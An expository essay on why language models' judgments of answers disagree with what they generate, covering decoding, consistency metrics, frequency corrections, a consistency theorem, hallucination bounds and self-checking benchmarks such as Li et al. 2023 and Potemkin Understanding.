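# Why language models' judgments disagree with what they generate

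## What is compared when a model answers and when it judges

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues, and chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one. People can ask a model a question, or they can show it an answer to the same question and ask whether that answer is right. The two replies often disagree. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) opens with an example from September 2023, when ChatGPT answered "what is 7+8" with 15 and then replied "False" to "7+8=15, True or False".

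This is a single exchange with a chatbot from three years ago, so it proves little by itself. But every reader knows the sum, so the error in the second reply is obvious. In the cases people care about, they usually don't know the right answer yet. They ask a chatbot whether it is sure, or have a model grade answers, including its own, and then it matters a lot whether the grading deserves more trust than the answers.

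A model is called the generator when it is asked to produce an answer, and the same model is called the validator when it is asked to judge a given answer. The validator's reply is the verdict. A generator–validator gap is any systematic disagreement, in either direction, between what a model generates and what it judges correct.

### From probabilities to answers and verdicts

A model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns those scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give a simplified example with a four-word vocabulary and the opening "So long and thanks for". Softmax turns scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 into probabilities of 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for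 "that".

That is still only a list of probabilities. Some rule has to pick one token, append it to the text and run the model again, and the name for such a rule is decoding. Greedy decoding takes the likeliest token every time, here "all". Random sampling draws a token according to its probability, so "all" comes up 44 times in 100 and "that" still comes up 8 times. A setting called temperature lies between the scores and the draw. The software divides each score by the temperature τ before applying softmax:

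p(i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

where uᵢ is the score of token i. At τ = 0.5 the probability of "all" rises to 0.59, and at 0.1 it reaches 0.95, which is close to greedy decoding. At τ = 10 the four words are nearly level, between 0.23 and 0.27. The model has learned exactly the same things in each case. Only the rule for drawing text from it has changed.

*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that greedy decoding maximizes the probability of each next token, not the probability of the whole answer. Suppose one opening word has probability 0.6 and its best continuation has 0.5, while another opening word has probability 0.4 and its best continuation has 0.9. Greedy decoding picks the first opening and produces an answer with probability 0.30, although the other answer has probability 0.36. So even without randomness, a model may not generate the answer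 to which it assigns the highest probability.

A model judges by the same mechanism it uses to answer, which is predicting how a prompt continues. To get an answer, Jurafsky and Martin give the model a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, followed by "A:", and look for "Charles" and then "Darwin" among the likely next tokens. To get a classification, they give it a statement that stops just before the label, such as "The sentiment of the sentence … is:", and compare the probabilities of "positive" and "negative".

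*RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) pairs the generator prompt "A poodle is a kind of", for which "mammal" is one possible answer, with the validator prompt "Is it true that a poodle is a mammal?" The probability of "mammal" after the first prompt doesn't have to match the probability of "Yes" after the second, and it shouldn't match exactly, because "mammal" competes with "dog", "animal", "pet" and everything else that could finish the sentence, whereas "Yes" competes with little except "No". A model could give "mammal" a probability of 0.2 and "Yes" a probability of 0.95 without contradicting itself.

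Rodriguez and colleagues put both numbers on a comparable scale by using log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a probability p. A probability of 0.2 has log-odds of about −1.4, and 0.95 has about 2.9. For the validator, they divide the probability of the "yes" tokens by that of the "no" tokens, which is nearly equivalent. The levels still differ, so they ask that the two sets of log-odds rise and fall together. If "mammal" scores above "reptile" as a continuation, the model should be more likely to answer "Yes" when asked about mammals than about reptiles. This standard is stricter than checking whether a model judges the one answer it gave to be correct, because it also covers all the answers the model might have given.

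### Agreement and accuracy

The simpler standard, still the common one, is generator–validator consistency, the share of cases in which the model's verdict agrees with what it generated. It doesn't measure whether either is correct. Taking correctness into account gives four possible outcomes.

| | Verdict: "correct" | Verdict: "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| **The answer is right** | Consistent, and both roles are right | Inconsistent, and the verdict is wrong (as with 7+8=15) |
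| **The answer is wrong** | Consistent, and both roles are wrong | Inconsistent, and the verdict is right |

The lower left cell deserves the most attention. A model that names London as the capital of France and then confirms that answer is consistent but wrong. Li and colleagues, whose benchmark measures consistency across six kinds of task, state that a model can be consistent even when its generator and validator are both wrong. In the lower right cell, inconsistency is desirable because the validator has rejected a wrong answer.

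A made-up example shows how much the two measures can differ. A model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. Its validator accepts 50 of the 60 right answers and 10 of the 40 wrong ones. Consistency is 60%, because the validator accepts 60 of the 100 answers. But 80 of its verdicts are correct, since it accepts 50 right answers and rejects 30 wrong ones. The generation–verification gap, which is judging accuracy minus generating accuracy, is therefore 20 points.

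If the validator instead labels every answer "correct", consistency rises to 100%, verdict accuracy falls to 60%, and the generation–verification gap is zero. Endorsement bias, a tendency to answer "yes" or "correct" regardless of the answer shown, therefore inflates consistency while making the verdicts useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Researchers need to rule out this bias before reporting a consistency figure.

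A validator can also do worse than the generator. Suppose it rejects 20 of the right answers and only 10 of the wrong ones. Consistency is 70%, higher than in the first case, but only 50 verdicts are correct, which is 10 points below the generator's accuracy. A model judges its own answers more accurately than it generates them exactly when the validator rejects more wrong answers than right ones.

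Researchers have reported gaps in both directions. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) says that studies usually find models better at judging answers than at generating them. Engineers rely on this when they draw many answers from a model and keep the one that a judge prefers. The paper also cites a report of the opposite, in which models were better at writing oracles (the rules that determine whether a software test passes or fails) than at classifying which oracles were correct.

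Equal raw accuracy at answering and judging doesn't mean equal skill, because someone who guesses verdicts by tossing a coin will be right half the time, while someone who guesses capitals will almost never be right. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, correct for this by subtracting what a validator would score by always giving the more common verdict. If only one candidate answer in ten is wrong, a validator has to exceed 90% accuracy to score above zero. They also note that the choice of wrong candidates matters, since "The capital of France is Banana" is far easier to reject than "The capital of France is London". The candidates may come from the model itself or from someone else, such as a user. Consistency makes sense only for the model's own answers. Accuracy can be measured on either, but the results may differ because a model's own errors may be exactly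 the ones that look plausible to it.

### Facts, computations and matters of taste

Davidson and colleagues trained models on invented facts to see when they learn to generate the facts and when they learn to verify them. They divide generation–verification gaps into at least three classes, and object to the way researchers often speak of the gap as one phenomenon.

Factual gaps concern recall and recognition. A model may fail to produce "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, yet accept it when someone proposes it. Factual gaps are the easiest of the three to study under controlled conditions because there is a right answer, which researchers can in principle trace to particular sentences in the training data.

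Computational gaps arise because some solutions take much more work to find than to check. Finding the two primes that multiply to 8,633 takes many divisions, but checking that 89 and 97 are correct takes one multiplication. Davidson and colleagues connect this to the distinction in computer science between P and NP, which are roughly the problems a computer can solve quickly and the problems whose solutions it can check quickly. They say that for many problems, finding a solution is provably harder than checking one. This is an overstatement, because nobody has proved that P and NP differ, although most computer scientists expect that they do. Correctness is again clear-cut, but skill at calculation seems to draw on widely scattered training text, so its origins are hard to trace.

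An aesthetic gap resembles the gap between critic and artist. Many people can tell that Shakespeare's prose is superb but can't write anything like it, and a model may likewise prefer a stronger model's essay to its own. Aesthetic questions have no agreed true answer, so we can't measure accuracy in the strict sense, only agreement with a stand-in such as human ratings. We can still compute consistency as easily as before.

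The borders between these classes are not sharp. For example, 7+8=15 could go in either of two classes, depending on whether the model calculates the sum or has memorized it from its training text. But the division helps with conflicting findings, because a result about capitals is weak evidence about proofs and weaker evidence about poems. Davidson and colleagues treat it as an open question why some gaps favour the generator and others the validator.

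### Three explanations and what each predicts

Why would one model, with one set of learned numbers inside it, disagree with itself at all?

Producing and judging answers may be separate competences. Davidson and colleagues argue that, for factual knowledge, generation and verification are distinct capabilities with different learning dynamics. Rodriguez and colleagues give a reason to find this plausible, since the generator must select from an enormous set of possible answers and the validator from a handful. If the competences are separate, the gap between them should depend on how the model learned each one, including how often the training text stated a fact and what the model trained on afterwards. Training should be able to improve one ability ahead of the other, or weaken one without weakening the other. Rephrasing the question should not eliminate the gap, because the model has a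 real deficit in the weaker role.

Another possibility is that the model has a single competence and the measurement distorts it. Psychologists have long distinguished competence, the knowledge underlying an ability, from performance, the behaviour that an observer sees. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) illustrates the difference with two students, one who passes a test by cheating and one who knows the material but fails from anxiety. The anxious student is the relevant example here. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) use the term "task demands" for the challenges in a test that are unrelated to the ability it is meant to measure. They argue that a model has the same distribution over continuations after a given question whether a researcher samples an answer from it or compares the probabilities of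 listed options.

Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.3, the most likely wrong answer 0.2, and spreads the rest over many others. Choosing the more probable of those two answers gives the right one every time, while sampling at random from the whole distribution gives it only 30% of the time. The scores differ by 70 percentage points even though both come from the same distribution.

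The wording of a prompt can cause a similar problem. A prompt that ends in "True or False" creates a new distribution, which is affected by any bias the model has toward either word. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) proposes that a model's competence, if it has any, is most naturally found in the probabilities it assigns to strings of text, and that its response to a prompt is performance. Someone who thinks judging is a separate skill would not accept that a stated verdict is merely a noisy readout of the generator's probabilities.

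If differences in sampling or wording cause the gap between a model's answers and its judgments, the gap should shrink when researchers use the same decoding rule, question phrasing and visible options for both roles. But a model given a list of options is no longer generating in the ordinary sense, so if the gap closes under those conditions, the researchers may have removed either an artifact of the comparison or the generation task itself.

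The remaining possibility is that a model has an internal judgment that does not determine its output. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) defines a moral version of this, a judgment-action gap. The researchers ask a model, as an observer, which option in a scenario is right, then make it the agent in a matched scenario and record what it does. They compare the action with the model's own judgment, so a gap means the model acted against what it had called right.

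This explanation predicts that the information that an answer is wrong is available while the model is generating that answer, and that the answer comes out wrong anyway. If the information appears only once the finished answer is there to be read, the model couldn't have used it while generating, and the case looks more like two separate competences. Output alone can't distinguish these cases. *DistressBench* (2026), a test of how models respond to people in crisis, notes that leaving something out and being unable to produce it look the same in the output, so telling them apart takes a further measurement on the model itself.

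One such measurement looks at the hidden state, the internal numbers that a model computes on the way to each token. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measure what information is available in a model separately from whether its actions agree with that information. They caution that this does not by itself identify the cause of a failure. Researchers can sometimes read information in the hidden state that plays no part in how the model computes its next token. To show that the model could use a judgment, they would have to intervene on it and see the output change.

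A model's verdict is also output, so it needs the same scrutiny as its answer. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) points out that a verdict can be wrong because the model judged incorrectly, or because it judged correctly but stated that judgment incorrectly. Either could have happened when ChatGPT called 7+8=15 false.

The three explanations can all hold for a single question. If the training text mentioned a fact only a few times, the model might learn it well enough to recognize the right answer but give that answer a probability of only 0.3 when it has to produce it. This is a difference in learning. Random sampling would then miss the answer seven times in ten, while greedy decoding might find it. As the model produces a wrong answer, its hidden state may also carry some sign of the error without affecting the next token. An experiment that matches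 the decoding would remove only part of this gap, so people who blame sampling and people who believe in separate competences could both claim that the result supports them. The useful question for any one kind of task is therefore how much of the gap each explanation accounts for.

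## Theory: how generating and judging should relate

To judge how much of the gap between a model's generating and judging is a fault, we need to know how closely the two would agree in a faultless model. The standard in *RankAlign* is that the generator's and the validator's log-odds should rise and fall together. To measure this, Rodriguez and colleagues pair questions with right and wrong candidate answers, compute both log-odds for every pair, and take the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line and 0 when the two scores have no linear relation. For the generator, they use only the probability of the answer's first token, which they found informative enough in most cases.

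Unlike a count of agreements, this correlation can't be inflated by a simple endorsement bias. If a validator leans towards "Yes" by the same amount on every question, all its log-odds shift up equally, which doesn't change the correlation. But if both roles separate right answers from wrong ones, the points form two clumps, and the correlation is high even when the scores within each clump are unrelated. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore also report the correlation for right and wrong answers separately. They tested Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, on questions about what kind of thing something is. The correlation was 0.76 over all candidates, 0.55 among the right ones and 0.45 among the wrong ones. On trivia questions from TriviaQA, where every candidate was right, it was only 0.19.

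Two of their examples help explain such figures. Gemma-2-2B prefers "Yes" when asked whether a poodle is a mammal, but "mammal" is such an unlikely continuation of "A poodle is a kind of" that it ranks 554th among their examples. The model answers "No" when asked whether olives are fruit, yet "fruit" is its most likely continuation of "Olives are a kind of". The olive case looks like a real contradiction, but I doubt anyone would say the same of the poodle case, since "dog" is the more natural ending.

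### Answers that are right and rarely said

Valid answers compete for probability in this way even when they mean the same thing. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gave this effect its name. In one of its examples, a model must choose what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the only sensible option is "Whirlpool bath". The model can give that option a low probability because "Bathtub", which isn't on the list, takes up so much of the probability. In another example, GPT-3 ranks "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but ranks "Canada" higher when the correct option is written as "U.S. of A."

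A validator, unlike a generator, can give every right answer a high score. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about the name for a sudden blockage of the heart's blood supply. A validator should accept both "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction", but nobody would expect a generator to use the technical term as often as the everyday one. Among right answers, the raw correlation depends in part on how often people use each phrase, so a low value overstates the inconsistency. Juan Diego Rodriguez is the first author of both papers, so this partly corrects his own earlier standard.

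Holtzman and colleagues propose correcting an answer's probability for how common the answer is. Take the prompt "The bar closed because" with the options "it was crowded" and "it was 3am". GPT-3 gives "it was crowded" the higher probability, but "it was 3am" is the better answer because bars usually close at a set hour. Dividing each option's probability by its probability after the word "because" alone reverses the order. The corrected score measures how much the mention of the bar closing raises an option's probability. With the largest GPT-3 model, the correction raised accuracy from 33% to 58% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. Across eight model sizes, it was best or tied for best on 62.5% to 87% of the datasets.

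To check that competition was the cause, Holtzman and colleagues reversed one dataset, putting the options first and having the model predict the same sentence after each, so that the options no longer competed. The log-probabilities of "it was 3 AM" and "it was 3:30AM" had differed by 4, a factor of about 55 in probability, but in the reversed version the two scored the same. Holtzman and colleagues conclude that competition was the main reason for the low uncorrected scores, though their accuracy figures support this less well than the example does. Uncorrected scoring improved in the reversed version for only four of the eight model sizes, and for the largest its accuracy fell from 85.2% to 83.6%. The reversed sentences also read less naturally, which may have hidden some of the gain.

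The correction can also reduce accuracy. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, the largest model fell from 73.5% to 63.3%. Many of the right answers there are stock phrases, so how common an answer was helped indicate whether it was right, and the division removed that information.

### A theorem about a consistent agent

Holtzman and colleagues offered their correction as a heuristic. In 2026 Rodriguez and colleagues derived a similar correction from a description of how a consistent agent would answer questions.

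Suppose a question has a finite set of possible answers, each either valid or not, and an agent is unsure which are valid. The agent assigns a probability to every possible list of valid answers. Asked for an example of a noble gas, it might give most of its probability to the correct list of seven elements, some to a list that omits oganesson, and a little to one that wrongly includes nitrogen. When it judges an answer y, it accepts y with probability val(y), the total probability of all the lists that contain y.

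To generate, the agent draws one list according to those probabilities and then picks an answer from it. It may pick very unevenly, naming helium often and xenon almost never. The one restriction, which Rodriguez and colleagues call the support constraint, is that it never picks an answer that isn't on the list it drew. Let s(y) be the average probability of saying y, given a list that contains y. The probability of generating y is then

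gen(y) = val(y) × s(y)

Now ask the same agent for a wrong answer. It draws a list in the same way and picks something that isn't on it. If s′(y) is the average probability of saying y, given a list that leaves y out, then

wrong(y) = (1 − val(y)) × s′(y)

Dividing the first equation by the second and rearranging gives the theorem, which holds whenever val(y) lies strictly between 0 and 1:

val(y) / (1 − val(y)) = gen(y) / wrong(y) × r(y), where r(y) = s′(y) / s(y)

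The left side is the validator's odds that y is valid. The right side is the generator's probability of saying y when asked for a right answer, divided by its probability of saying y when asked for a wrong one, times a residual term r. If r is 1, taking the logarithm of the right side gives log gen(y) − log wrong(y), the frequency-corrected generator score. A common phrase should be likely under both requests, so the subtraction cancels the effect of its frequency and leaves the agent's belief about whether it is valid.

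An example with invented numbers shows the cancellation. Suppose the agent judges two noble gases, helium and oganesson, each to be valid with probability 0.9, but names helium far more readily under either request.

| | Helium | Oganesson |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of judging it valid | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Probability of saying it, if on the list of valid answers | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| Probability of saying it when asked for a noble gas | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 | 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0009 |
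| Probability of saying it when a wrong answer is wanted and it is off the list | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| Probability of saying it when asked for a wrong answer | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 | 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001 |
| Corrected generator odds | 0.45 / 0.05 = 9 | 0.0009 / 0.0001 = 9 |
| Validator odds | 0.9 / 0.1 = 9 | 0.9 / 0.1 = 9 |

The generator's raw log-odds are −0.2 for helium and −7.0 for oganesson, while the validator's are 2.2 for both. The agent is perfectly consistent, although these values would look like a serious mismatch on the measure in *RankAlign*.

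Without any assumption about r, gen(y) can't exceed val(y), because s(y) is a probability and can't exceed 1. A consistent validator is therefore always at least as confident in an answer as the generator is. In *RankAlign*, Rodriguez and colleagues wrote the opposite, that the validator should not be more confident than the generator. In their examples, "mammal" can be a very rare continuation without any inconsistency, but the olive case breaks the limit if "fruit" is more probable as a continuation than "Yes" is as a reply.

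### What real models do to the theorem

Beyond that limit, r accounts for any remaining difference between the two sides. Rodriguez and colleagues assume that r is close to 1, and concede that they can't check this even on fairly simple questions. I think the assumption is implausible as stated, but also stronger than they need. Many things aren't noble gases, so an agent that believed helium wasn't one probably wouldn't name it half the time when asked for a wrong answer. If it did so 5% of the time, the corrected odds for helium would be 90, ten times the validator's. If the corresponding rate for oganesson also fell tenfold, its corrected odds would be 90 too, and the two answers would still be tied. Ranking the answers to one question, or correlating their log scores, only requires r to be about the same for every candidate.

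Other assumptions are more clearly false. Rodriguez and colleagues say that language models have no internally consistent set of beliefs behind their replies to different prompts. They also expect the probability that a model gives a wrong answer when asked for one to be the hardest of the three quantities to estimate, because developers seldom train models to give wrong answers. They treat answers as either valid or invalid, which doesn't allow for an essay that is partly right.

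The support constraint matters most for explaining why models disagree with themselves. An agent that obeys it never says anything it believes to be wrong at that moment. A model whose internal judgment doesn't govern its output breaks this constraint, so the theorem describes a model without that failure. Decoding can also break the relation. Under greedy decoding, the agent in the example might say "helium" every time. Its rate of saying helium would then be 1, above the 0.9 at which it judges helium valid, even though its beliefs haven't changed. The theorem is therefore best read as describing a model's probabilities before any decoding rule sharpens them.

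Rodriguez and colleagues first applied the corrected score to existing models without further training, and later used it as a training objective. One version of the correction subtracts the log-probability of the answer when the prompt asks for a wrong answer. The other subtracts the answer's log-probability when there is no question, which is close to what Holtzman and colleagues did. When the task was to name members of a category, the correlation between generator and validator for one Gemma model rose from 0.32 to 0.48 with the wrong-answer version and 0.50 with the no-question version. On IFEval, a set of writing tasks with exact requirements such as an email containing ten placeholders, it rose from 0.16 to 0.25 and 0.44 respectively.

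They report that both versions improve the correlation on every task, but their own figures show that the no-question version lowered it from 0.34 to 0.22 on HumanEval, a set of programming exercises. That version did get better at scoring correct programs above incorrect ones. This may be because they rewrote every correct program with its variable names in capitals to make it correct but unlikely. A correction that rewards unlikely text will favour those rewritten programs regardless of what the programs do.

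Frequency therefore accounts for part of the apparent gap, and much of it on some tasks. But no corrected correlation in these tests exceeds 0.50, and it's hard to tell how much of the remaining gap is due to inconsistency and how much to a poor estimate of the correction.

### Must judging be easier?

An agent can be consistent and still be wrong, so none of this settles whether generating or judging should be more accurate. Many people expect judging to be more accurate, by analogy with P and NP. Rodriguez and colleagues appeal to the same idea in *RankAlign*, where they call answering and checking computationally distinct problems and cite Garey and Johnson's 1979 textbook on problems that computers can't solve quickly.

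A problem is in NP if its solutions have certificates, short pieces of evidence that a fixed procedure can check quickly. A completed sudoku is its own certificate, because anyone can check the rows, columns and boxes for repeats, but filling in a very large grid may take an enormous search. If P and NP differ, some problems in NP have no quick method of solution, and for those problems judging an answer is easier than generating one.

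But the argument works only if the answer contains the evidence needed to check it, and many answers don't. The obvious way to check that 7+8=15 is to add 7 and 8, which is also how one finds the answer. It's easy to confirm that a delivery route is under 500 kilometres long, but nobody knows a quick general way to confirm that no shorter route exists. Nothing in the word "Canberra" shows that it is the capital of Australia, so the judge needs the same stored fact as the person answering. Seeing the name may help the judge recall the fact when the question alone would not, but that depends on how memory works, which complexity theory doesn't address.

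Matters of taste have no agreed procedure for judging. We can still reasonably expect judging a poem to be easier than writing one, because a critic sees the whole poem, whereas the poet has to commit to a first line before the last one exists. But this isn't guaranteed, since a critic with poor taste gains little from seeing the whole poem.

A long proof is clearly easier to check than to find when it is written in a formal language that a program can check line by line. But proofs in ordinary prose skip steps, and filling in a skipped step can take as much insight as finding it did. Mistakes in checking also add up. A checker who is right about each step 99% of the time, with independent errors, would pass a flawless 200-step proof only 13% of the time. The checker also has to follow whatever approach the writer chose, while the writer was free to pick one she understood.

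A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, so a validator that must reply "Yes" or "No" at once can do very little computation to check an answer, even when the check is easy in theory. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK and told it to give only the number. In ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and found the one D. A validator limited to one word is in the same position as DeepSeek-V3, and it may be judging an answer that the generator had hundreds of tokens to work out.

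### A bound on generation errors

Kalai and colleagues also make a mathematical case that generating is harder than judging. They argue that to produce a valid answer, a model must implicitly judge whether each candidate is valid. They use this to derive a bound for base models, which have learned to predict text but have not been trained further as assistants.

Divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and assume that the training text contains no errors. Now set a classification test called Is-It-Valid. Half of its items come from the training distribution and are valid, and the other half are errors drawn uniformly at random from E. The classifier is the model's own generation probability with a cut-off: a text counts as valid if the model would generate it with probability greater than 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The bound is

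err ≥ 2 × err_IIV − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, err_IIV is the share of test items that the classifier gets wrong, and |V| is the number of valid texts. δ is the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the cut-off and the share of the training text that does. When there are prompts, |V|/|E| becomes the largest number of valid answers to any prompt divided by the smallest number of wrong answers to any prompt. That smallest number also sets the cut-off.

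The proof treats each side of the cut-off separately. Above it, the classifier's mistakes are errors that it accepts. Each makes up at most 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with probability greater than 1/|E|, at least twice its share of the test. Below the cut-off, the mistakes are valid texts that the classifier rejects. If these make up a share b of the training text, they make up b/2 of the test. The probability that the model's output falls below the cut-off must be within δ of b. Valid texts below the cut-off account for at most |V|/|E| of the model's total output, because none has a probability above 1/|E|. The rest of the output below the cut-off is errors.

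Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary training keeps δ small. If the model put too much or too little probability above the cut-off, rescaling those probabilities would improve its predictions, and training tends to make such easy improvements. Later training to be an assistant can increase δ, so the bound may be weak for a finished chatbot. A program that looked up a few stored answers and otherwise said "I don't know" would make no errors, but its δ would be large.

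Suppose, for example, that people ask a model for the birthdays of 100 individuals equally often. It always gives the 80 birthdays it knows correctly, and for the other 20 it guesses uniformly among 365 days. Leaving aside "I don't know", each question has one valid answer and 364 wrong ones, so the cut-off is 1/364. Each guess has probability 1/365, just below the cut-off, so the classifier accepts the 80 known birthdays and rejects everything else, including the 20 correct birthdays the model doesn't know. Those 20 are a fifth of the valid half of the test, so err_IIV is 10%. The accepted birthdays make up 80% of both the model's output and the training text, so δ is zero. The bound is 20% − 1/364, or 19.7%, and the model's actual error rate is 19.9%.

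*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives a lower bound on how often a calibrated model invents arbitrary facts like these. The later paper puts this bound at roughly the share of such facts that appear only once in the training text. If a fifth of birthdays appear only once, a base model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

In the worked case the classifier is 90% accurate and the generator about 80%, but this gap doesn't show that judging is easier, because the classifier's score hasn't been corrected for chance. On a scale where guessing counts as 0 and perfection as 1, its 90% becomes 0.8, the same as the share of birthdays the model knows. The factor of 2 in the bound is this correction. Apart from the two small terms, the bound means that a model can't generate more accurately than it classifies after the correction, but it doesn't follow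 that classifying is the greater skill.

Good classification doesn't guarantee good generation either. Suppose a model gives a person's true birthday half the time and one particular wrong date the other half. Its classifier accepts both dates and rejects the other 363. It scores 99.9% on the test because a randomly chosen wrong date is rarely the one it accepts. The generator is still wrong half the time, and the bound only requires an error rate of at least zero. If the same classifier checked the model's own answers, it would accept all of them.

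The "classification" in this theorem is also calculated from generation probabilities, not from what the model replies when someone asks whether an answer is right. The proof doesn't use those replies, and they wouldn't change any term in the bound. A chatbot that answers 15 to "what is 7+8" with probability 0.99 has classified 15 as valid in this sense, even if it then calls 7+8=15 false. Conversely, a model that can't find the factors of 8,633 may give "89 and 97" a tiny probability, so the cut-off rejects them. The same model might still multiply the two numbers when asked to check and correctly say "Yes".

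## Tests in which a model checks its own answer

In the simplest test of generator–validator consistency, a researcher shows a model its own reply in a new prompt, asks whether the reply is correct, and measures the percentage of times the model says yes. Endorsement bias alone can bring that percentage to 100%, so Li and colleagues designed their 2023 benchmark to counter it.

One is to ask for wrong answers as well as right ones. A random draw decides which kind the model has to produce, and the validator then judges the result without seeing the request. The pair counts as consistent if the validator says "True" to an answer that should be right, or "False" to one that should be wrong. If it accepts a share a of the answers that should be right and a share b of those that should be wrong, then on average

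consistency = (a + 1 − b) / 2

A validator that accepts everything has a = b = 1 and scores 50%, the same as a coin toss. Milder endorsement bias also cancels out. Suppose a validator accepts 85% of the answers that should be right and 25% of those that should be wrong. Its score is 80%. If a greater tendency to say "True" raises both rates by ten percentage points, the score stays at 80%, but the simple count rises from 85% to 95%.

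The test can also replace the yes-or-no question with a choice between two options in random order. After a model rewrites a sentence to be funnier, it sees the original and the rewrite, labelled A and B, and has to say which is funnier. Because the order is random, a model that always answers "A" scores 50%.

### Six tasks in 2023

In three tasks, Li and colleagues randomly asked the model for either a right or a wrong answer. In arithmetic, the model adds or subtracts numbers of up to five digits. In what they call plan arithmetic, it gets an equation such as 4×19 + 3×11 = 109 and has to change one number on the left so that the total is 52 (replacing the 4 with a 1 works). In the third task, it gives a harmless or a harmful reply to a harmful question.

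The other three tasks use shuffled options. For trivia, the model writes one correct and one misleading answer, such as "Walter" and "John" for Bruce Willis's real first name, and later picks out the correct one. Style transfer is the rewriting task described above. In prompt prioritization, the model has to write in a persona's voice even when the assignment conflicts with the persona's beliefs, and the validator then picks which of two personas probably wrote the text.

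They ran the tests in June 2023, so the scores are now history. All are percentages, and guessing would give 50.

| Task | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | text-davinci-003 | Alpaca-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 75.6 | 67.7 | 84.4 | 53.9 |
| Plan arithmetic | 62.0 | 66.0 | 60.0 | 50.2 |
| Harmful questions | – | – | – | 51.6 |
| Trivia | 95.3 | 89.6 | 86.9 | 79.9 |
| Style transfer | 94.3 | 92.6 | 85.7 | 74.6 |
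| Prompt prioritization | 52.0 | 79.6 | 68.0 | 49.0 |
| Average | 75.8 | 79.1 | 77.0 | 59.9 |

The first three models, all from OpenAI, gave the same stock reply to every harmful question, so Li and colleagues left that task out of the averages. Alpaca-30B, an open model, averages 61.5 over the same five tasks. GPT-3.5 has a higher average than GPT-4 only because of the prompt prioritization task. Without it, GPT-4 would lead by 81.8 to 79.0.

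These scores also don't measure exactly what their name suggests, because the verdict has to match the request rather than the answer. Suppose a model is asked for a wrong answer to 7+8, gives 15, and then correctly judges 15 to be right. The model has failed to follow the request but hasn't contradicted itself, yet the pair counts as inconsistent.

One of the paper's examples has this problem. The persona is an advocate for gun control, and the assignment is to write about the benefits of the Second Amendment. The sample reply abandons the persona by starting with the claim that the right to bear arms is critical. The validator then reasonably attributes the text to a supporter of the Second Amendment, and the pair fails the consistency test. GPT-4's 52% on this task may therefore reflect which instruction it followed more than confusion over what it had written.

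In one case, we can estimate how much of the inconsistency came from the generator. When Li and colleagues had Alpaca-30B write out its reasoning, its consistency on plan arithmetic rose from 50.2% to 71.2%. They separately report that its validator was right 97% of the time on this task and its generator 44%. If we assume the generator always succeeded at the easy task of producing a wrong equation when asked for one, even a faultless validator would yield a consistency of only (44 + 100)/2, or 72%. So nearly all the remaining inconsistency probably came from the generator failing to solve problems and the validator correctly rejecting its answers. This large generation–verification gap lowers the consistency score just as a validator's arithmetic errors would.

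### Models that reject their own examples

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) ran a similar test on 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques such as slant rhyme, 9 concepts from game theory and 11 psychological biases. Each of nine models had to write five examples and five non-examples of every concept. In a separate prompt for each item, the model then judged whether what it had written was an example. Half of the 2,880 items should be non-examples, so a model couldn't do well by always saying yes.

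Mancoridis and colleagues measure "incoherence", which is the rate of disagreement doubled so that guessing scores 1 and perfect agreement scores 0. They give a range of 0.02 to 0.64, although the lowest score in their table is 0.03, for OpenAI's o3-mini. GPT-4o has the highest score, 0.64, which means it disagreed with itself on 32% of items. The overall score is 0.22, or disagreement on 11% of items.

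The results vary widely by subject. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.04 in game theory, slightly worse than guessing, and 0.44 in each of the other two areas. A game theory example is usually a table of payoffs that has to satisfy several inequalities at once, and a model that writes the numbers without reasoning first can easily break one. Models that reason at length before answering mostly did better. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.04, against 0.13 for DeepSeek-V3, which answers directly. This agrees with what happened when Alpaca wrote out its reasoning, and with the theoretical point that one-word replies leave little room for computation. But reasoning doesn't explain all the differences, since Gemini 2.0 Flash, which also answers directly, scored 0.09 and beat the reasoning model o1-mini at 0.16.

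Mancoridis and colleagues interpret the disagreements as conflicting notions of the same idea inside one model. Some may be. But if a model makes a mistake in a payoff table meant to show strict dominance, then correctly classifies the table as not an example of it, the model has a single, correct notion of strict dominance that it failed to apply when generating the table.

The better-known part of the paper is a separate benchmark that compares defining a concept with using it. In its opening example, GPT-4o has to fill a gap in a poem so that the lines rhyme ABAB. The model explains the scheme correctly, ends a line with "soft" where it needs a rhyme for "out", and then, when asked, says that the two words don't rhyme. A "potemkin" is a model's failure to use a concept even though it has correctly answered questions that would prove understanding in a person. The term comes from Potemkin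 villages, which were façades with nothing behind them.

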